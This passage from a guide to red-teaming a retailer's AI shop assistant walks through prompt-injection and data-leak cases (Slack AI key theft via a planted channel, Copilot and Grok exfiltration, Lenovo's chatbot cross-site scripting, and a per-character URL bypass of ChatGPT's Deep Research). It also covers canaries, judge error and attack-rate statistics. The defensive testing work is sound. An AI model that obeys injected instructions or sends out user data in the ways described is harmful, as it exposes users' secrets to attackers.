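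The designs also don't protect the answer from injection. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with an injection that makes the model always recommend that hotel. The model misuses no tool and returns the false result through the proper channel. An injection in a leaflet could similarly make the model enter 120 months in the form instead of 24, and the software would accept the number because it is within a plausible range.

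The retailer can check a warranty term against its own product database. If it has no record, the assistant can name the leaflet as its source and tell the customer to confirm the term with the manufacturer. These steps also help when a leaflet states a false warranty in its visible text. Such a leaflet contains no injection, so an assistant that ignored every hidden instruction would still repeat the false term.

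## Leaked keys, system prompts and private data

An assistant can leak private data because it follows hidden instructions, because a customer asks for the data, or because a customer mistypes an order number and gets a stranger's address. To fix a leak, an operator has to know where the secret was. It may have been in the context, in a database or mailbox that the feature can read, or in the model's training data.

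### Where the secret was

Everything in the context can affect the output, and the model has nowhere separate to keep confidential text. Suppose the retailer put the service key in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. That instruction would make a leak less likely but wouldn't rule it out, and if the key leaked, the fault would lie with whoever put it there. Personal details in the context carry the same risk. According to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, xAI added each user's username, handle and region to the system prompt of its assistant Grok, so anyone who hijacked a conversation could get at least those details.

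Other secrets enter the context only when the software fetches them. If the shop assistant discloses a stranger's order because the software didn't check it against the signed-in account, the fault is in the lookup, and a better model wouldn't fix it. Retrieval has a similar weakness. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* explains that a retriever returns the passages most similar to the question regardless of who is allowed to read them, so one question can bring up both a public help page and a confidential personnel record.

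A model can also reproduce text from its training data. Training makes the model more likely to produce the token sequences in that text, and a passage that appears many times may come out word for word. The model doesn't look this text up, so a permission check can't prevent this. Whoever left private text in the training data is at fault. The retailer rents its model and can't change what the supplier used, but it could create the problem itself by training the model further on old customer chats. Deleting a customer's order record afterwards wouldn't remove what the model had learned from her messages.

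### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how one employee could steal a colleague's API key, a secret string that lets one program use another. The attack ran in five steps:

1. The victim stores the key in a private channel that only she can read.
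2. The attacker creates a public channel with himself as its only member. He posts an instruction there for Slack AI to follow when someone asks about the key.
3. The victim asks Slack AI for her key. It searches every message she has permission to read, including those in public channels she never joined, and puts both the key and the instruction into the context.
4. The model follows the instruction. The victim sees an error message with a link to sign in again, and the link's address contains her key.
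5. She clicks the link, and her browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, but he didn't need to know the key or have access to the private channel. He also had to guess what the victim would ask, and she had to click. He would have been hard to trace, because the answer cited only the victim's own channel and his message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In another demonstration, a request to summarise a manager's messages produced a phishing link, but this time the answer cited the attacker's channel.

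PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every workspace member can search, and called this "intended behavior." The reply explained why Slack AI could read the attacker's message, but not why it put a key from a private channel into his link. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and SC Media reports that Slack announced a patch the next day. Slack didn't confirm that it had patched the same flaw, although its notice mentioned a researcher's blog post of 20 August.

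The companies also disagreed about severity. Salesforce, which owns Slack, said that someone with an account in the same workspace could phish for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors companies' AI suppliers, said an attacker could steal anything a user put in a private channel. It thought the danger had grown on 14 August, when Slack AI began reading uploaded files, because an outsider could then hide the instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it, though it hadn't tested this. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stressed that the key was only an example and thought Slack's first reply showed that the company didn't yet understand the problem.

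Salesforce described how likely the attack was, while PromptArmor described how much it could expose. The need for an account is a real obstacle at a firm of ten people who trust one another, but a much smaller one at a company with thousands of employees and contractors.

Slack AI applied the victim's permissions correctly, since she was allowed to read both messages. The leak happened because the attacker's text could control the answer and Slack displayed a link whose address the model had written.

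### Copilot and Grok in August 2026

Two reports describe leaks that didn't require the victim to click anything in the assistant's answer. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns Microsoft's Copilot Personal. The victim clicked a link that led to Copilot's real website and contained the attacker's prompt. An undocumented setting in the address made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded, as if the victim had typed it.

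If the user had connected her Gmail account, the prompt could make Copilot search her email. In one test, Copilot found a message containing a password, put the password into a web address and used its web page summariser to request that address. The request looked ordinary to monitoring software. A related flaw allowed a web page to add instructions to Copilot's memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them, even if she changed her password.

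Varonis, a security company, reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026. Varonis knows of no attacks outside its own tests. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes the flaw to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Varonis names Copilot Personal instead, and a notice from the United Nations University says the attack didn't affect the business version.

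The confusion may come from SearchLeak, an earlier flaw that did affect the business version. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how Varonis found it. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed emails, calendar details and files. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

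*Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, 2026) describes an attack that began when a user asked Grok to summarize a web page. The page contained instructions in a form that content filters couldn't read. Grok followed them and opened an address on the attacker's server. The address contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything she had typed in the conversation. Grok didn't ask for her consent or display a warning.

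Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June, received an acknowledgement with no date for a fix, and could still repeat the attack on 19 August. Ars Technica reported that it still worked the next day. Adversa AI, which sells protection against such attacks, gives no success rate for this one. xAI had closed the earlier report from Embrace The Red, saying the flaw had no practical impact, although that attack had worked on three volunteers at the first attempt.

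The victims had given Copilot access to their email, and Grok needed the conversation to answer, so neither leak required the assistant to read anything it shouldn't have. Both products lacked an effective check on what they sent out.

### Lenovo's chatbot

A chatbot can also expose a secret that the model has never read. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes such a flaw in the assistant on Lenovo's website. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the attack took one message of about 400 characters, which began with an ordinary request for a laptop's specifications and then asked for the answer in a format that browsers can treat as code.

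The chatbot's answer contained a hidden link. When the link failed to load, the browser sent session cookies to the attacker's server. A session cookie is a string that lets a website recognise someone who has already signed in. These cookies belonged to Lenovo's support staff, so an attacker could have used them to read live and past chats without a password. Lenovo confirmed and fixed the weakness, according to Nearshore Americas' *Lenovo Fixes CX Chatbot After it was Found leaking Sensitive Data*.

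The cookies were in the employees' browsers, not in the model's context or training data. The chat software let the browser run the model's output as code, a long-known web flaw called cross-site scripting. A tester who only searched the chat for secrets would miss this flaw. The retailer's scope excludes real staff, but its red team can open test conversations on a copy of the staff screen.

### Whether a disclosed system prompt is a break

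OWASP, a community of security specialists that publishes lists of common software risks, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Attackers can infer many of its rules from the assistant's replies without seeing the wording. Testers often report a revealed system prompt as a break, but in OWASP's view the fault is a password in the prompt, or a permission rule that only the model enforces.

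OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. The entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policies and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). OWASP still tells operators to assume outsiders can discover this material.

The new edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second and hidden context eighth. A vote among practitioners accounts for three quarters of the ranking's weight, and 7,714 recorded incidents account for the rest. Severity within the hidden-context entry ranges from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* puts a prompt with no secrets or security rules at the lower end. Prompts that contain passwords are at the upper end, as are systems that rely on the prompt's secrecy to decide what a user may do.

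F5's *Module 7*, part of the security company's training course, treats leaks as more serious and compares a disclosed prompt to disclosed source code. Wiz says prompts often contain business logic, workflow rules and tool permissions. These can help an attacker, just as knowing the airline's policy helped the simulated cheat in the tests by Nakash and colleagues. An operator may also have spent months writing its prompt and not want a competitor to copy it. But well-designed software stays secure when attackers can read its code, and OWASP says the same should be true when they can read a system prompt.

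The retailer can judge how much a leak matters by asking what would go wrong if it published the prompt on its website. The 30-day rule is already public. Knowing the $100 limit might encourage a customer to split a large return into several small ones, so the refund software should add them together. If the prompt also included an instruction to treat anyone who typed a code word as an employee, a leak would let any customer pose as staff, and the retailer would have to replace the code word with a proper staff login. The report should rate these weaknesses by their consequences, and record the disclosure itself as informational if the prompt contains nothing else of value.

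### Invented keys and how to recognise them

A tester who presses a model for a key may get a fake one that looks real. Many keys consist of a fixed prefix followed by random-looking characters, and models have been trained on public code and manuals that show this format. Models can also generate fake customer addresses and system instructions.

Repeating the request helps somewhat in checking whether a leak is real. If ten attempts produce ten different keys, at least nine can't be the one the tester is looking for. Ten identical answers don't prove that the key is real, because a model can repeat an invented one. Adversa AI extracted system instructions from Google's Gemini and found that the text stayed the same across extractions and matched copies that other researchers had published. The match with published copies is good evidence, but only Google can confirm that the text is genuine.

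A model's statements about its own product need checking too. During the CoSnitch research, Varonis asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. Copilot's answer described an undocumented setting as no longer working. The researchers built a link with that setting and it ran the prompt, which showed that the setting was real and still worked.

The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting canaries. A canary of 16 random lower-case letters and digits has 36^16 (about 8 × 10^24) possible values, so the model has practically no chance of guessing it, and any output that contains it is a real leak.

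The absence of a canary is weaker evidence, because the assistant may quote a different part of the prompt, or write the string backwards or encoded. Varonis encoded its stolen data in base64, partly to get past filters that look for passwords. The program that searches for canaries should therefore decode common formats, and check tool requests and outgoing web addresses as well as answers. If a suspected secret has no canary, an engineer at the retailer compares it with the real one. The tester shouldn't try a suspected key, because a genuine one could open systems outside the scope.

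Suppose the red team makes 600 attempts and records 31 suspected leaks. For this test, the signed-in customers' addresses also contain canaries. A customer may see her own address on her screen, so the program reports those canaries only if they appear in a request to an outside server. These results are invented:

| Suspected leak | Number | With a canary | What the retailer found |
|---|---|---|---|
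| A string that looks like the service key | 14 | 0 | The key was never in the context, and all 14 strings were inventions |
| Text from the system prompt | 11 | 9 | Of the two without a canary, one quoted a real paragraph and one was an invention |
| Another customer's address | 4 | 3 | The lookup had returned three orders without checking the account, and the fourth address didn't exist |
| The signed-in customer's address in a request to a test server | 2 | 2 | A line in an uploaded leaflet had caused the request, and the screen showed only a warranty answer |

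Fifteen of the 31 suspected leaks were real, and only five of those exposed customer data. A team without canaries or an engineer's check might have put the 14 invented keys at the top of its report and missed the two requests that never appeared on screen.

### Repairs

All five serious leaks exposed an address, but they need different fixes. For the three that came through the lookup, the software must take the customer's identity from her login and return only her orders, whatever order number the model requests. OWASP likewise recommends checking permissions outside the model, in software that auditors can inspect. A retrieval system should remove passages the user isn't allowed to read before adding search results to the context.

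Permission checks wouldn't stop the leaflet attack, because the customer was entitled to see her own address. The retailer can reduce what such an attack exposes by making the lookup return less data. If the customer asks when her boots will arrive, the lookup needs to return only the item and the delivery date.

Keys should stay out of the model's context. The model can write a request for an order, and the software can attach the service key afterwards, so no prompt can make the model reveal the key. Operators have less control over secrets that users leave in messages and emails, as the victims did in the Slack and Copilot demonstrations. Anyone whose key or password may have leaked should replace it.

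The retailer also has to control where the assistant can send data. Its website can display the model's links as plain text and block outside images, and its server can refuse to open addresses the model supplies. Narrower restrictions are easier to get around, as EchoLeak showed and OpenAI later found. After researchers stole Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, OpenAI stopped the tool from adding data to web addresses. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how the security company Radware got around this with a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit. The tool could spell out the data by opening one address per character, so a 16-character key would take 16 requests. OpenAI then stopped the tool from opening links in emails unless the links were in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them.

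The shop assistant needs only a few links, so the retailer can be stricter. The model chooses from a fixed list of the retailer's own pages, and the software inserts the address. An outsider can't see which page the customer opens, so they learn nothing from the model's choice. But customers can't click through to a parcel carrier unless the retailer builds that link too.

To prevent a flaw like Lenovo's, the website has to display the assistant's output as text and never run it as code, on both staff and customer screens. Developers can also set session cookies so that scripts on the page can't read them. A filter that searches outputs for known secrets is a useful extra protection, but encoded data may get past it.

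None of these measures removes private text that a model has memorised. If the retailer trains a model on old chats, it should first delete names, addresses and order numbers, then plant a few canaries in what remains. If the trained model can complete a canary from its first few characters, it has probably memorised other passages too.

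## Searching for breaks and measuring how often they occur

Once the retailer and the red team have agreed on the scope, the attackers and the definition of a break, the testers search for inputs that cause breaks, then measure how often those inputs work. They need separate attempts for the measurement, because the search keeps inputs that succeeded, sometimes by luck, so its results overstate how often they work.

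### The working loop

Testers follow the same steps for each property. Suppose they are checking that the shop assistant never promises a refund outside the returns policy, and they play the customer with the worn boots.

1. Choose a property: The testers write down the property, the attacker and the number of attempts they plan to make.
2. Try simple inputs: They ask for the refund, since plain requests often worked in the tests by Nakash and colleagues.
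3. Vary the input: They change the reason, the tone, the language or the channel, one at a time. If they changed all four at once and got a promise, they wouldn't know which change mattered.
4. Extend the conversation: They ask again after a refusal, or build up a false story over several messages.
5. Log everything: The software saves failed attempts as well as successful ones, since nobody can calculate a rate without both.
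6. Judge the result: A person or a program decides whether the answer violates the property.
7. Reproduce the break: The testers repeat the input in new conversations, and run a control without the part they think caused the break.

The last step also filters out lucky results. Suppose the testers try 50 wordings 20 times each, and every wording has the same 5% chance of success. There is a better-than-even chance that at least one wording will succeed four or more times, which looks like a rate of 20% or higher. If they run that wording another 200 times, the new rate will probably be close to 5%.

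### People and programs as testers

A person can notice that an odd answer hints at a weakness and follow it up, but repeating the same attack 200 times is slow and dull work. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, automates much of the loop. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists its main parts:

- Targets are the systems under test, here the private copy of the shop assistant.
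- Datasets hold the prompts to send.
- Orchestrators carry out an attack strategy, either in single messages or over several turns.
- Scoring engines judge the answers.
- Memory stores the results.

PyRIT also supports semi-automated work. A tester could write ten promising openings, have the program run each one 200 times overnight, and read the flagged answers in the morning.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%. But the 100% combines the results of participants in a contest that attracted more than 500 people, so a single hired tester might not beat the automated search. The retailer should use people to look for new kinds of attack and a program to measure how often those attacks succeed.

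### How errors by the judge distort the count

Ordinary software can reliably detect some breaks, such as a leaked canary (a planted string). In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked a canary through 950 runs of AI agents built on five models. The string entered the context in every run, so the models differed only in what happened afterwards.

A refund can be promised in many different ways, so a person or a second language model has to recognise the promise. Model judges are fast, but Nasr and colleagues warn that inputs designed to fool a model can fool the judge too. An automated attacker rewarded for each attempt the judge marks as a success may also learn to trigger the judge's mistakes instead of causing real breaks. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

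Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the count when breaks are rare. Suppose 10,000 attempts contain 100 real breaks, a rate of 1%. The judge misses 10% of the breaks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers. It therefore flags 90 real breaks and 198 harmless answers, 288 in all. The reported rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms.

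Let p be the true rate, m the share of breaks that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate q is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The testers can work back to the true rate with

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%. The formula requires estimates of both kinds of error. People can find the false alarms by reading all 288 flagged answers, but the missed breaks are harder to find because there are only 10 among the other 9,712 answers. A random sample of 100 of those has about a 10% chance of containing even one. It is more efficient to write 100 answers that clearly break the rule, in varied wording, and see how many the judge catches.

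### From one try to many

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, so an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 will probably work for someone who tries it 100 times.

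The same reasoning applies when the testers find no breaks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no breaks in 300 independent tries would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 such tries without a break, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

This bound is for a single try, but the customer with the worn boots has time for about 200 messages. If each message were a separate try with a 1% chance of success, she would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer wanted that chance to be no more than 5% over all 200 messages, which allows a rate of only about 0.026% per try. To support a claim that the rate is that low, the testers would need roughly 11,700 independent tries without a break.

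### Injection rates by number of attempts

Developers' figures show how far real attacks depart from the first formula. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is Anthropic's report on the tests it ran on the model. It covers a benchmark of 28 scenarios with 1,130 indirect injections from a public contest. The last column below gives the formula's result, based on the rate for one attempt.

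| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The gap is larger for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

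The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose an attack has an 8% chance per try in 60% of the scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate would be 4.8% for one try, 34% within ten tries and 60% within 100, close to the figures for Opus 4.5. The formula overstates the risk here because it applies an average rate to scenarios where more tries don't help. The retailer should therefore calculate a separate rate for each channel and type of request.

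Anthropic also tested its models against an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An operator who saw only the 0.56% figure might think attacks almost never work.

These comparisons have limits. On the benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but used other companies' public services, which may have had them. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in how its models compare.

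Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) acknowledges the progress but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case. Even a 2% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is a serious risk if thousands of customers upload files.

### Tries that are alike

The upper bound of 1% assumes that the 300 tries vary in the way an attacker's would. Sending one message 300 times tests only that message. Some tests also set the model to always pick the most probable token, as He and colleagues did for the AI agents they attacked. Repeating the same input would then normally give the same output, and 300 tries would reveal little more than one.

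Suppose testers try ten wordings 30 times each and none work. If they drew the ten at random from everything an attacker might write, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such wordings work. Real testers don't draw at random, so even this bound is optimistic.

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) criticize most existing indirect-injection benchmarks for replaying the same attack text across runs. They propose a test in which a language model writes new attacks as it goes. Both work at StackOne, a company that connects AI agents to other software.

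### Thousands of attacks, few weaknesses

A program can write thousands of different messages and still repeat itself, as the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues did. The November 2026 study by He and colleagues shows why this repetition matters when a developer trains a defence on the attacks.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new attack methods on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

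They repeated the comparison with Llama-8B and a second training method, and added a third collection from their own system, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked after training.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward for resisting attacks | 11 | 19 | 8 |
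| Qwen3-4B, copying normal behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward for resisting attacks | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying normal behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Rewarding an attacker for variety doesn't necessarily prevent repetition. RL-Hammer has such a reward, but the RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test whether repetition explained the weaker defences, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the trick behind each attack and built a list of the common ones. At regular intervals, they measured how well the list accounted for attacks from an unrelated collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped rising early, although the attacker was still succeeding.

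Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports the same figures as the paper, but his summary that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack holds only for the two older attackers. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and produced the strongest defence, so collecting more attacks does no harm if they are different enough.

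The evidence is weaker than the size of the collections suggests. If the results of 19 and 11 came from independent samples, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten. The other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those differences is in the opposite direction. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the figures don't estimate how often attacks work in general. The attacking model was small and made about 250 attempts per task.

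He and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has checked the variety scores against human judgements, and that they haven't shown that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence. The collections differed in size and in how the attackers gathered them. The best support for their explanation is that PIPETTE's collection gave the lowest count in all four rows, but the people who built PIPETTE produced this result.

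The study is a good reason for the retailer to count distinct weaknesses as well as successful messages. Suppose a test produces 180 forbidden promises. In 150 of them, the tester falsely claimed that an employee had approved the refund. In 25, an uploaded receipt showed a false delivery date, and in the other five, the assistant applied an old Christmas policy from the help pages. The team has found three weaknesses, and the last may be the most urgent, despite producing the fewest promises, because honest customers could trigger it.

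Testers can group breaks by the trick used, as well as by who wrote the text, where it entered the system and what effect it had. They can check a group by testing whether one repair stops every attack in it. If the retailer fixes the false approval and 40 of the 150 messages still work, those 40 probably exploit a second weakness.

*AutoPI* (2026) finds that most earlier tools for automated injection attacks aim for a high success rate and don't report how varied their attacks are. It also finds no standard set of techniques for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences. Two teams can therefore count the same breaks differently, so each should publish its rule for grouping them.

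### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, so the first formula can understate the risk. Failed attempts by an attacker who never learns are also weak evidence of how an attacker who does learn would fare.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after testing with a fixed set of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. In the new tests, the attackers adapted to each defence, and their success rate was above 90% against most of them.

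| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Four detectors did little better. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

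The study also gave its attackers far more resources than most customers have. They had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, could see the detector's confidence scores. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how likely a customer with one free evening is to succeed.

A weaker attacker can make the same kind of defence look much better. When He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on Llama-8B with their small attacking model, the more successful of two adaptive searches broke only 5 of the 40 tasks (12.5%). The tests differed in other ways too, but a low success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

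The retailer's testers should therefore know which defences the assistant uses, even if the customers they play wouldn't. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red teams this information. A customer may discover the defences by trial and error, but the testers have only ten days and can learn about them faster from a document.

### The public competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition that produced the largest set of human attacks on AI agents. The security company Gray Swan hosted it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for a share of $171,800. They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could see the results immediately and try again.

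They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded. This gives three quite different success rates:

- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded.
- Across all models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.7% of user sessions.
- Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour, a rate of 100%.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's own tests, where direct injections seldom worked on GPT-5.6 and those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. A team that tested the shop assistant only through the chat box would probably underestimate its weaknesses.

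The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked. They are also out of date for some models. Anthropic stopped reporting this benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

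The judging may have inflated the count. An AI system judged each attempt first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had a reason to appeal if they wrongly missed a prize, but not if they wrongly received credit. The retailer can avoid this problem by having people check a sample of the successes as well as the disputed failures.

### When to stop

Before they start, the testers should set separate stopping rules for the search and the measurement. The search can end when the testers have used up the attacker's budget, or when a set number of varied attempts has produced no new weakness. For the boot customer, this might mean ten testers with one evening each, followed by 300 attempts from people who haven't seen the earlier ones. If any of those 300 attempts produces a new kind of break, the search continues.

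A measurement should run for a fixed number of attempts, because stopping at the first success exaggerates the rate. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and a tester stops at the first break and reports one divided by the number of attempts. If the break comes on the third attempt, the tester reports 33%. Averaged over many such tests, the reported rate would be about 4.7%.

Some findings justify stopping the test at once. If an attack reveals what may be a real customer's address, the rules of engagement require the testers to stop and call the retailer, even if they have finished only 12 of the planned 200 attempts. The report should then give the incomplete figure and explain why testing stopped.

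### What the report must state

VentureBeat's February 2026 account of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card shows how misleading an injection success rate can be without its test conditions. In one coding environment, injections failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

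For each weakness, the retailer's report should therefore state:

- Version: The date, the model, its settings, the system prompt, and the filters and tools that were active.
- Attacker: The attacker model, and anything the testers knew that this attacker wouldn't.
- Attempts: The number of tries, different wordings and turns per conversation, including all failures.
- Rate: The number of breaks and what the team counted, such as "12 of 200 conversations". Here the rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%.
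- Control: The result of the same test without the suspected cause.
- Judge: Who or what judged the answers, and how often a check found the judge wrong.
- Grouping: How the team decided which breaks belonged to the same weakness.
- Consequence: What the break did or could do to a customer, another person or the retailer.

The report should also list the properties for which the testers found no break, with the number and variety of attempts, because "no leaks found" could mean 20 attempts by one person or 20,000 by several people and a program.

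### Retesting after every change

A test result applies to one version of the feature. Anthropic's figures for indirect injection show that a newer or more capable model isn't always safer. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

| Model | Writing code | Operating a computer's screen | Using a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
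| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 was almost as hard to attack as Sonnet 5 when writing code, but attacks succeeded about 32 times as often when it used a browser. An operator that judged a new model only by its coding results would have missed this.

Changing a single setting can also raise the success rate of attacks in one test and lower it in another. When Anthropic switched off extended thinking in Opus 4.8, the success rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test.

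The retailer should rerun its tests whenever it changes the model, its settings, the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the help pages. Even a new sentence about refunds in the system prompt can change how the assistant responds to a leaflet. If the supplier offers fixed model versions, the retailer should use one, so that the model doesn't change before the retailer has tested the new version. It can also repeat a small test every month in case something changed without notice.

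A retest should include attacks that worked before, ordinary questions the assistant used to answer correctly, and some new attacks. Old attacks show whether a fix still works, but they become less informative as developers learn to block them. Anthropic replaced its earlier benchmark for this reason.

The testers also need enough attempts to detect a change. Suppose an attack worked in 12 of 200 conversations before a repair and in 6 of 200 afterwards. The rate seems to have halved, from 6% to 3%, but chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, they would need about 750 conversations with each version. PyRIT or a similar program can run these overnight, but people still have to check the answers it flags.
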